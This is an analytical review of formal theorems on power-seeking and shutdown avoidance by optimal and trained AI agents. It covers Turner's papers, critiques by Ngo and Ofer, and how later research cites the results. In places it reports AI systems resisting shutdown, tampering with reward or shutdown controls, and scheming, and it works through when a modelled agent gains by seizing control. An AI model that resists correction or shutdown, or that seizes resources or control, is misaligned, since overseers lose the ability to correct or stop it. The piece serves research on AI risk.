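Suppose an agent chooses between two next states, one that gives access to three lasting outcomes and another that gives access to only two of those three. With uniformly random rewards, the best of three outcomes averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the first state has more POWER. But the probability that going to the first state is optimal is only 1/3, because the extra outcome is the best of the three only a third of the time. Otherwise, the agent does better by choosing the second state.

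On AXRP, Turner compared this to someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. They could gain more power by spending a little time upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too, but for almost every destination it is quicker to go there directly.

The two measures can differ because POWER is an average, so it reflects how much an extra option is worth, while "most" only counts how many reward functions favour each action. They agree when the agent must choose irreversibly between two separate sets of lasting outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other. Moving towards the larger set then tends both to give the agent more POWER and to be optimal if it maximises average reward. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The paper's title is therefore accurate for environments that meet its conditions, but the paper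 disproves the claim that optimal agents always maximise their power.

### The remaining limits

Besides the equal counting and the designers' choices, Turner and colleagues state several limits:

- The results cover only optimal policies. In complicated environments, they write, "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal".
- The models are finite, and the agent always sees the whole state it is in.
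- The symmetries have to be exact. Irregular chance events can spoil the match that Theorem 6.13 needs, and the paper leaves sets of outcomes that are "almost similar" to future work.
- The paper has no formal account of "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

The first limit affects the definition of POWER as well as the theorems. POWER counts every option that exists, including those the agent could never find. Turner and colleagues observe that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They sketch a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about, and later papers studied the wider problem of agents that aren't optimal.

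The last limit matters most for the debate about AI risk. An agent that keeps its options open might harm people by doing so, or it might not affect them at all, as in the eight-state example, which includes no one but the agent.

### From the proof to the off switch

In the discussion section, Turner and colleagues move from MDPs to a hypothetical real-world agent and use bolder language. The paper's main claims are not all equally well supported.

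| Claim | Standing in the paper |
|---|---|
| Average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any one given resting state, if there are others | Proved |
| Average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible" | Extrapolated from the proof |
| The key conclusions will carry over to less idealised agents and environments | Expected, without proof |
| When γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense | Conjectured |

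The second claim adds two things to the first, though it reads like a report of it. It assumes that an MDP with a single shutdown state and several other lasting outcomes is a good model of a person reaching for an off switch. It also replaces "for most members of every orbit" with "generally", which most readers will take to mean that the typical agent someone might build would resist. The sentence before it makes the weaker claim that the results "suggest" that relying on deactivation "might not work". A writer who quotes only the bolder sentence is quoting accurately, but is passing on an interpretation of the theorem.

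Turner and colleagues label their claim about resources a conjecture. Thorstad complains that they offer it "without extended argument", which is true of the 2021 paper. Turner added a short argument in the dissertation: someone with $1,000,000 and two years should be able to reach many more end states than someone with $1,000 and two months. Extending this argument, Turner speculates that optimal policies tend to seek almost all resources. People want those limited resources for other purposes, so such policies would tend to work against human interests.

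The argument has some force within the model. In the detour example, the POWER-seeking route added only one outcome to the other two, so it was not optimal for most reward functions. If gathering money adds thousands of outcomes to a handful of others, the best outcome will usually be among those added, and the delay doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about the long run. But the argument relies on Turner's intuition about the sizes of the two sets and on counting every arrangement of rewards equally. The conflict with people also comes from outside the theorem, since the paper has no formal account of when POWER-seeking harms others.

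Turner's own summaries vary in strength. On AXRP he said that the paper by itself shouldn't be "a significant update for real world AI risk", because it deals with optimal policies and full observability. His dissertation, a year later, omits the 2021 statement that the results don't prove superintelligent agents will seek power. It keeps the warning that real policies are rarely optimal, and adds that the next chapter addresses this by extending the results to other ways of making decisions. The abstract makes the stronger claim that, because most agent goals conflict with ours, the theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This infers a probability for an agent that someone has built from a count of possible goals, which requires an assumption like Tarsney's.

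## Later theorems on suboptimal and trained agents

People who object that the 2021 theorem covers only optimal policies are likely to be told that later theorems have removed that limit. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) gives a version of this reply, citing one later paper for extending the argument to broader classes of decision-maker and another for showing that power-seeking can remain likely "even if training does not produce perfectly optimal policies". The first claim is right, but the second is wrong about which limit was removed. That result, by Krakovna and Kramar, still assumes that the agent behaves optimally in training. It does not assume that the agent goes on pursuing the reward it was trained on.

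### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the 2021 proof depends on a property they call retargetability, not on optimality. A decision-making procedure has parameters, such as the utilities it assigns to outcomes. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single rearrangement of those parameters turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

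"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" uses the example of a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a Pac-Man who picks the ending with the highest utility dies. If the utilities of death and the cherry are swapped, he eats the cherry instead. The same swap turns every assignment in which death has the highest utility into one in which he eats the cherry, so the pairing argument from the 2021 proof also applies.

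Swapping death with the apple also turns a fatal assignment into a harmless one, and it never produces an assignment that the cherry swap produces. Each fatal assignment therefore corresponds to two harmless ones that no other fatal assignment shares, so among assignments that favour either death or fruit, at least two-thirds favour fruit. In general, if the larger set of outcomes contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. With 500 copies, the larger set's share is at least 500 out of 501, or 99.8%. Turner and colleagues had conjectured this general result for optimal policies in 2021.

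Pac-Man does not have to choose well for any of this to hold. The table shows his chance of dying under five ways of choosing. Each column covers two of the six possible assignments of 10, 5 and 0.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ending | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst ending | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
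| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| At random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A Boltzmann-rational agent can choose any outcome, with a probability that grows exponentially with the outcome's utility. A satisficing agent picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3. Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour fruit under each of the first four procedures. By their own figures, only a third do so for the satisficer and the rest are ties, but the theorem still holds because it ignores ties.

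The theorem covers even agents that choose at random or choose the worst ending. Turner and Tadepalli call heading for the fruit power-seeking because a dead agent has no options left. By that standard, an agent that picks at random tends to seek power because there are two fruits and one ghost. The theorem's breadth therefore shows that the counting argument requires very little of the agent, and is not strong evidence about intelligent machines.

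Turner and Tadepalli's result applies only to retargetable procedures, meaning those whose choices can be changed by changing the utilities. A procedure that always picks death, whatever the utilities, isn't retargetable. A more practical case is the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans in the hope of avoiding extreme ones. The result applies to quantilizers if every plan starts out equally likely. Suppose instead that a quantilizer draws on a stock of plans of which 90% end in accepting shutdown, and that it picks from the top half. The other plans can fill at most a fifth of that half, so the agent accepts shutdown at least 80% of the time however the utilities are assigned, even if shutdown has the lowest.

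### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also proved a result for a simple learner that tries different actions, estimates their rewards and then takes the one that seems best. As a harder case, they considered Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items.

Turner and Tadepalli asked whether an agent would leave the first room of a video game. An agent that picks the screen it most wants to see after 1,000 steps, and then brings it about, will leave under most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside. Real training doesn't search every possibility. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to reach three more rooms, one of which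 holds a sword. If it stayed in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more to it than the sword, so swapping the two rewards would make it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be even more retargetable.

This analysis reasoned about the game and included no experiment in which agents sought power. It also showed that the same theorem can give opposite predictions depending on whether the parameters retarget the first move or the final outcome, a complication that retellings could easily miss. Suppose the player dies unless the first move is to climb down the ladder. A procedure that is retargetable over the five possible first moves tends to choose one of the other four and die, whereas one that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over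 final outcomes as more worrying but also more useful, since people want machines they can direct toward many different tasks.

Turner and Tadepalli then speculate that more impressive learning algorithms will probably be more retargetable, and that different rewards may train different internal goals into an agent. They write that once reinforcement learning is good enough, "trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world", and that the agents of 2022 were safe only because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour. That last remark is now dated, because some models tried to avoid being shut down in tests from late 2024 onwards. But the forecast depends on the speculation as well as the theorem, and Turner and Tadepalli say plainly that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. They list an aligned agent and an agent that isn't retargetable among the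 cases where the results give no cause for concern or don't apply.

### Goals that fit the training

The 2022 theorem counts parameter settings regardless of which ones training would produce. Krakovna and Kramar tried to fill that gap, starting from the fact that an agent's behaviour in training is usually consistent with more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's training behaviour is optimal.

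They then assume that the agent learns one goal from this set, with every goal equally likely, and that it meets a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else. From there it can't return to any state it saw in training, so the rewards of the states it can reach from there never affected its training. Reassigning those rewards therefore gives another goal in the set.

If the learned goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives a goal that leads a sufficiently patient agent to avoid shutdown. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that favour one choice lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least two-thirds for two states and 99% for 99. Because every compatible goal is assumed to be equally likely, the same bound applies to the probability that one trained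 agent will avoid shutdown, given that its goal favours one choice.

The result depends heavily on how the model gives rewards. In the 2021 model, an agent that has shut down receives the shutdown state's reward at every step forever. Krakovna and Kramar's agent receives it only once, but receives another state's reward each time it revisits that state. Suppose there are two rooms the agent could stay in, the discount rate is 0.9, and the rewards for the rooms and shutdown are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Staying in a room is worth ten times its reward. Even if shutdown has the reward of 3, the better room is worth 20, so the agent avoids shutdown in all six arrangements, well above the guaranteed two-thirds.

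If the rewards are instead −1, −2 and −3, staying in the better room gives a total reward of at most −10 and shutting down gives at least −3, so the agent shuts down in all six arrangements. Krakovna and Kramar exclude this case by assuming that no reward is negative, an assumption they would like others to relax. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, mention an agent from earlier work that loses reward in every state except shutdown. This agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it switches itself off as soon as it can.

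The equal-likelihood assumption is harder to accept, and CoinRun gives a reason to doubt it. Training didn't constrain the rewards in levels the agent hadn't seen, so nearly all the compatible reward functions assign arbitrary rewards there. An agent with a goal drawn uniformly at random from that set would probably behave haphazardly in a new level, but the real agent ran to the end, as it always had. Training seems to favour goals that extend old habits in an orderly way. Counting compatible reward functions can't establish whether those goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown, so the conclusion may still be right but would need a different argument.

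### When an agent that accepts shutdown stays that way

Krakovna and Kramar consider a situation quite unlike training. Gunter and colleagues instead start with an agent that already accepts shutdown and prove two results about what happens if its surroundings change slightly.

One later theorem covers agents whose policies are close to optimal for a known reward function. If every such agent shuts down within N steps on average in the original setting, then in a sufficiently similar setting, agents somewhat closer to optimal will shut down within N + 1 steps on average, unless they "play dead". An agent plays dead by going to a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the model, and it can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

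Gunter and colleagues' other result is for fixed systems such as language models. It doesn't need a reward function, so it can be applied without knowing the model's goals. They represent each input as a point in the model's internal space and prove a limit on how quickly the chance of not shutting down can rise as inputs move away from those in testing. This could reassure a developer who keeps deployment close to the tests, but much less so once the inputs are very different. Krakovna and Kramar had very different inputs in mind, so the two papers don't conflict.

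### Theorems about a particular agent

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves an older result that doesn't rely on counting goals. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent uses resources to act in each region, and some actions yield new resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it always finds an optimal strategy. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. If it can gather resources there, eventually recover whatever it used to get them, and do better elsewhere as a result, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

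In the toy example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s, and it can burn a digit for the energy to change another. If the agent doesn't care about a region of ten digits, and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere, it burns at least nine of the ten. Caring about the region doesn't protect it either, because the agent then turns the region's 0s into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

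This result applies to any single agent that meets the conditions, but the conditions specify much about what the agent wants. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute that Soares then led, introduced the subject as strategies that "tend to be useful for most possible ends", but the theorems don't count the ends for which this is true. They also don't establish the paper's broader claim that "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources", since they guarantee only that the agent takes some. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system may not find the strategies open to their all-knowing agent, and say that the theorems confirm Omohundro's and Bostrom's intuitions only to the extent that such simple models apply to reality.

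That last condition is easy to omit and to restore. *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a LessWrong post about the paper, at first used "proven" without qualification. A reader pointed out that someone still had to work out how sensitive the result was to changes in the toy model and how relevant the model was to reality. The writer agreed and added "within the confines of a reasonable toy model".

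*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) also models a single agent. The agent earns a steady reward until people shut it down, and there is a fixed chance of this at each step. It can remove that risk permanently by seizing control, which carries a one-off penalty. With a discount rate of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the agent does better by seizing control if the penalty is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a 10% chance, the limit falls to about 3.7 steps' worth. With a discount rate of 0.5 and a 50% chance, the agent would not seize control even if there were no penalty.

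Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the most patient of these agents would need about a 51% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if trying carried no other penalty.

These thresholds follow from the reward that Saklakov gives the agent. His Proposition 1 goes further, stating that the optimal strategy avoids or prevents shutdown for "almost all reward functions". He says the 2021 theorem shows that the exceptions have probability zero when rewards are random, but it doesn't. For example, with three possible endings and independent random rewards, shutdown has the highest reward a third of the time.

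Tarsney works with decision trees instead of a Markov decision process, and his result takes its place in the table with the others.

| Result | Limit lifted | What it assumes instead | One agent or many possible agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | No need to count reward functions | The agent finds the best strategy and cares little about a region with useful resources | One agent that meets the conditions |
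| Turner and Tadepalli | Optimal policies | Changing the parameters can redirect the choice to the larger set of outcomes | Many parameter settings |
| Krakovna and Kramar | The agent pursues its training reward | Every training-compatible goal is equally likely, and the agent pursues its learned goal optimally | Many learned goals, giving a probability for one agent |
| Gunter and colleagues | Exactly optimal policies | The agent already accepts shutdown in a similar setting | One known model, or all near-optimal policies for one known reward function |
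| Tarsney | Rewards collected state by state | The agent maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn at random | Many utility functions |
| Saklakov | No need to count reward functions for the thresholds | Running pays, shutdown pays nothing and takeover always succeeds | One agent |

No row removes every limit, and neither does citing two rows together. Krakovna and Kramar use Turner and Tadepalli's theorem in their proof but apply it to an agent with an optimal policy, so the two papers together still don't give a theorem about suboptimal agents with goals learned in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more careful than most retellings. It lists optimal policies and training-compatible goals as separate settings, each with its own assumptions, and treats it as an open empirical question whether today's most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost at all.

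## What the theorem's author and its first readers objected to

Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 result dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. Years earlier, in an exchange of comments on LessWrong, Richard Ngo had argued to Turner that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". The optimal policy for a human, scored by reproductive fitness, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and would probably mean being born with an enormous amount of knowledge. Studying it would not show how actual people behave.

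### Spherical cows

Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, and that theorems about optimal behaviour are easier to prove than theorems about nearly optimal behaviour. In a footnote he admitted that the proofs cover only "tabular" algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses those for serious work. Ngo replied that, given the footnote, almost no interesting agent comes with such a guarantee. Ngo also did not think that one has to understand optimal behaviour first. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say with confidence that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

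Turner compared his model to the physicist's spherical cow, a crude starting point to which one adds the differences that matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. He called an optimal policy in a table "a cheat sheet" rather than extreme skill at a task, and said the two look alike only in very simple cases. He likened Turner's model to one that gives the cow infinite weight, which seems to predict that the cow will roll downhill but actually implies that the bottom of the hill will fall into the cow.

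Turner's best reply doesn't assume that agents act optimally. Even if some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, it would be silly to predict that clever agents will do it, because no real agent would find the series. The benefit of avoiding shutdown is much easier to find. People can already see that an agent can achieve most goals better if it stays on, so a machine that reasons better than people should see it too.

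This is a sensible argument, and I think it would survive if Ngo's only complaint were about optimality.

The theorem draws a goal from all possible reward functions, and Ngo's last point was that learned goals may be distributed quite differently. Training might easily produce agents that follow rules and rarely produce ones that plan towards outcomes. If so, almost any reward function would yield an agent that scores well and never seeks power. Turner accepted that this was "an important part of the story", but remained "highly skeptical" that studying the ideal case made anyone reason worse.

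He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made his work "way less impactful". He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", meaning what an agent wants, expressed in the concepts it plans with. He no longer thought they were informative about optimal policies for a reward function.

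### "Reward is not the optimization target"

That distinction comes from Turner's 2022 argument that "reward is not the optimization target". In the training methods he had in mind, the reward only determines how strongly the training program adjusts the network, and the agent doesn't have to think about it at all. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as a tendency to grab rubbish when it sees some. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, since pressing it all day would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

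If a very rewarding drug exists on the far side of the world, a tabular algorithm that keeps updating every state will pass the drug's high value back, step by step, until the agent sets off to get it. But a real learner doesn't get that update unless it tries the drug.

If reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming its goal, the 2021 theorem's count of reward functions isn't a count of trained agents. An agent trained on a reward function that makes avoiding shutdown optimal might never get a chance to do so during training, and so never learn to.

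People disagree about how far the slogan holds. Ngo, who had come to a similar view earlier, thought Turner had put it "far too strongly". In reply to a LessWrong question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern said that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner limited the argument to methods that don't plan with a model of the world. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that it won't arise by itself, and points to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Even if he is wrong, the 2021 theorem still applies only to optimal policies.

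### What Turner took back and what he kept

The change didn't appear in everything he wrote at once. The abstract of Turner (2022), the dissertation submitted that June, still has the bold line about an agent that would very probably resist correction. He was much more uneasy in the post presenting the 2022 paper. He called the theorems "really cool" and thought they were informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a choice leads to. But he had come to see the usual worries about utility maximisation as subtly misguided, and whenever he imagined sharing the paper, he felt that this would "just make it worse".

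In the same post he wrote that the 2021 paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly", and that the 2022 paper makes it less strongly because it discusses utility functions and learned policies. He said in a footnote that he had since added disclaimers on this point to the 2021 paper, which made it "at least passable in this regard". He added there that he still likes the paper, is proud of it and thinks it well written within its scope. He thought the 2022 paper "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic agents.

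By 2024 he was harsher about both papers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximisers had led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named the two papers.

The footnote belongs to the essay's main criticism, which is of the argument that training will probably produce "schemers", AI systems that fake good behaviour while pursuing other ends, because more possible goals fit scheming than fit honesty. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to a network learning to add four-digit numbers. Of all the functions that get every training example right, the share that also get more than half of the new sums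 right is too small for standard software to compute. Judging by that count, the network should fail on new sums, yet networks trained this way do learn to add. Turner concludes that counting the functions with some property doesn't show that training will probably produce one. So when he writes "irrelevant", he is criticizing the use of counts to predict the results of training, not the proofs.

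Turner didn't conclude that power-seeking is impossible. A commenter asked about training powerful systems for a very long time on the outcomes of their actions, until they learned to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because people who train for agency may well get it.

In October 2024 Turner described himself as "conflicted". He felt happy and proud of the 281 theorems in his dissertation, and he thought that the formalism captured meaningful concepts. But the papers treat reward as the agent's goal without arguing for it, and he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people about the practical relevance of optimal policies. A critic who reports that Turner has disowned the result overstates his position, because he only fantasised about a retraction and his worry was about what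 readers infer from the theorem.

### Ofer's objections

A commenter who posts as Ofer had raised different complaints while the 2021 paper was being revised. Ofer accepted that the theorems might prove something useful, but argued that they generally don't apply where chance plays a part, may not apply where the agent can move in loops, and don't apply to choices the agent can reverse. Ofer also thought readers would struggle to discover these limits, and that some of the informal claims made the theorems look more impressive than they were.

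One of Ofer's examples was another case in which seeking POWER is usually not the best choice. A car on a one-way street has five places to stop for good, the last of which is shutdown. Staying at the start keeps all five available, but it is best in only a fifth of the ways to assign five different rewards to those places. Turner replied that the car also ends up in shutdown in only a fifth of them, as one would expect from the theorem. He agreed that the draft should have stated, as the published paper does, that his claim about single choices requires separate sets of lasting outcomes.

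A longer argument concerned the draft's claim that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in the agent's way. Ofer objected that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, swapping the two outcomes gives another that favours a broken one. Turner answered that an agent can leave the vase alone and break it later, and narrowed the claim to breaking it "immediately", a word that now appears in the paper. Ofer wasn't satisfied, and the objection is right in the simplest model. If the only states after the first move are "intact" and "broken", exactly half of the reward functions that prefer one to the other favour breaking the vase at once. That even split still counts as "tending" to leave the vase alone, because the paper's "most" includes ties.

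### Testing the objection about chance

Ofer's most detailed objection was that Corollary 6.14, which the paper applies to Pac-Man, doesn't apply to a version with a ghost that moves at random. Ofer was right, because the corollary compares endings that the agent can be sure of reaching. The final screen shows where the ghosts are, so no policy in this version can guarantee a particular final screen.

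A small example shows why the gap matters. Suppose an agent can either shut down or toss a fair coin that leads to one of two other endings. Two of the three endings have a reward of 1 and the third has 0. If shutdown has the 0, the agent should toss the coin. In the other two arrangements, shutdown is worth 1 and the toss is worth only 0.5 on average, so the agent should shut down. The coin leads to more endings than shutdown does, but the agent can't choose between them, so they give it no extra options.

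The theorems can still apply when there is chance. Ofer asked for an example with randomness in every move. In a small one, an agent chooses one of three fair coins, each leading to its own two final screens, and both of the first coin's screens are forms of shutdown. Swapping the first coin's screens with the second's turns the first gamble exactly into the second, which is the match that Theorem 6.13 requires. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend to avoid the first coin. If the first coin lands heads 60% of the time, neither of the others matches it and the theorem no longer applies.

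So Ofer was right that randomness usually prevents the conditions from being met, but the example Turner and colleagues chose is an exception. According to Ofer, the ghosts in the ordinary game move at random only while they are harmless. A player who never eats the pellets that make them harmless faces no randomness and can be sure of reaching other endings, so the corollary's condition is met.

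### A log that changes the count

Ofer also found that adding a log of every action to the description of the world makes the tendency disappear without changing anything that happens to the agent. For example, an agent might make three choices between two buttons, one of which shuts it down if pressed first. Without a log, there is one shutdown ending and, if each later sequence leads somewhere different, four others. Shutdown is then best for a fifth of the ways to assign five different rewards to the endings. If a log keeps recording button presses after shutdown, there are eight possible logs, and four of them begin with the shutdown button. Shutdown is then best for half of the ways to assign eight different rewards to the logs.

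Turner accepted the result. He replied that the log is strange, because it keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent is dead, and that the goals people would give a machine rarely depend on such a record. Ofer countered that in a complex world the state may contain enough traces to reconstruct past actions even without a log. Turner's reply seems reasonable for most goals anyone would want to specify. But it relies on a judgement about which goals are realistic, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed not to need such a judgement.

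### Twenty definitions and a title

Ofer counted about 19 non-trivial definitions that a reader must master to understand the theorems. The published paper lists 22 in its main text. *Alex Turner’s Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* illustrates the effort involved. Its author spent the month of May on Turner's research, asked Turner questions on Discord and checked the answers with him in calls, but still skipped nearly all the proofs.

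Ofer worried that most people who cited the paper would go by its title, and advised against citing it as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Turner agreed with the advice but thought it no longer needed saying. He wrote that he had hedged the paper more carefully than almost any other work he could recall, and that "at some point, you're hedging too much".

The 2021 paper does contain hedges, but people also valued it for its authority. When Turner later wrote that he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner, another researcher replied that the work had helped convince machine-learning specialists that alignment is hard. This researcher had often pointed colleagues at DeepMind to the paper, because a formal paper from a leading conference was a much better reference for them than Omohundro's.

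## How research papers cite the theorems

Ofer expected most people who cited the 2021 paper to rely on its title, "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power". The title is a passable summary, since it includes both "optimal" and "tend to". But it leaves out that the environment must have certain symmetries and that the shutdown result covers only agents that maximise average reward. If Ofer was right, papers that cite the theorem should usually include "optimal" and "tend to" but omit the other two conditions.

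Eleven sentences that cite the 2021 or 2022 theorem, eight of them from 2025 and 2026, give a rough picture of how papers cite the theorems. Because the sentences were hand-picked, they can show how citations go wrong but not how often. A sentence is accurate if the theorem supports everything in it, omits a condition if adding a few words would make it accurate, and is stronger than the theorem if some of its words would have to be removed to make it accurate.

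### The authors' own restatements

In the 2021 abstract, Turner and colleagues write that "certain environmental symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power", and that many environments in which the agent could be shut down have these symmetries. They then say that "in these environments" most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They make the claim about heading towards larger sets of possible endings only for agents that maximise average reward.

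A year later, Turner and Tadepalli summarised the result in their own abstract: "In fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power". The 2021 abstract also assumes full observability, implicitly, through the term "Markov decision process", but it limits the claim to "these environments", a far smaller class. Read literally, the new sentence is false. The 2021 paper's appendix contains a counterexample in which the agent sees everything, yet seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. The new sentence also includes "staying alive" as a way the optimal policy seeks power, without the restriction to average reward.

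Turner and Tadepalli made this slip because they were about to discuss only the two conditions they kept. In their next sentence, they point out that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents needn't be close to optimal. They do mention the missing condition, the symmetries, in their section on prior work, but that section is near the end of the main text, where few people who only want a summary will look.

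Turner went further in the dissertation, writing that the 2021 paper shows that "most reward functions incentivize seeking power over the future". The matching sentence in the 2022 paper says that they "have optimal policies which seek" power. The dissertation therefore omits optimal policies as well as the symmetries. It also suggests that rewards act as incentives on a system in training, a view Turner was arguing against that same year. Turner and colleagues had also used the verb in 2021, but with a qualifier: a reward function incentivises power-seeking "under these conditions".

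### Other researchers' citations

Ngo and colleagues fit nearly all of the theorems' qualifications into one sentence. They write that in a wide class of environments, optimal policies for random reward functions "statistically tend" to head for states with high power. They don't mention the symmetries, but they make clear that the result doesn't hold everywhere.

Their word "random" is also more exact than it looks. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the rewards leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The count over an orbit then becomes an ordinary probability, as Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix, and the option that the theorem favours is at least as likely to be optimal as the other one.

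Three papers from 2026 also report the 2021 result accurately. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* says that optimal policies "statistically tend" to increase power under "certain structural conditions". *The Veto Variable* quotes the 2021 abstract and warns that the theorem concerns most reward functions "under symmetry assumptions, not literally all". *Institutional AI* repeats the abstract's claim about symmetries almost word for word.

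The text around that last citation is less careful. The section is headed "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals", and according to an earlier sentence, convergent goals appear in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives". The theorem supports neither claim. A reader who doesn't know what an environmental symmetry is will probably take the accurate sentence as technical confirmation of both.

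*The Veto Variable* is less accurate about the 2022 theorem. It describes retargetable decision-makers as "those whose objective can be re-parameterized across a family of goals", which omits the condition that changing the objective must redirect what the agent does. The description therefore also fits the learning algorithm DQN, which stays in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge whatever objective it is given.

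*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, reports a statistical tendency for power-seeking to be optimal "across a wide range of possible objectives". This keeps both conditions in the 2021 paper's title, "optimal" and "tend", but leaves out the theorems' conditions on the environment.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues with "mathematical validation" of Omohundro's argument within MDPs, by showing that optimal policies "seek to preserve" the value of having options. The sentence keeps the restriction to MDPs and optimal policies but omits "tend to", "most reward functions" and the symmetries. It is a borderline case because "optimal policies seek" can allow for exceptions, as "birds fly" does, but a stricter reader could judge the claim stronger than the theorem. A few added words would fix it. The paper also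 notes that these theories mainly concern reinforcement learning agents, which is a useful caveat in a study of language models.

*SysAdmin* (2026) goes well beyond the theorem. It introduces its test of power-seeking in leading AI models by citing Turner and colleagues for the idea that "sufficiently capable" systems with goals "will naturally seek power" to achieve "any goal". An accurate version would have to drop "any goal", because an agent rewarded only for being shut down has no use for power. It would also have to drop "will naturally" and replace "sufficiently capable" with "optimal". The claim also fits poorly with the paper's aim of measuring power-seeking, because if it were true, the test could have only one result for a capable enough model.

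Another benchmark paper, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), relies much less on the mathematics. It cites formal work on power-seeking only as a basis for treating the empirical question as "well-defined". The researchers gave ten models office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two of the ten accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. A theorem about optimal policies couldn't have predicted these figures, and the researchers don't suggest that it could.

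Legal writers don't need the 2021 theorem. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) asks who should have the authority to halt an AI system. To explain why a system might resist, Perez cites Omohundro and then three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. As Perez reports them, agents that meet certain seemingly modest conditions often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Perez adds that Thornley leaves open whether manipulating the button would in practice always require a greater sacrifice than these agents would accept. Thornley's theorems suit a lawyer's purpose better because a regulator has to deal with one system at a time and can at least ask whether that system meets their conditions, while the 2021 theorem's count of possible reward functions doesn't describe any particular system.

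### Critics' citations

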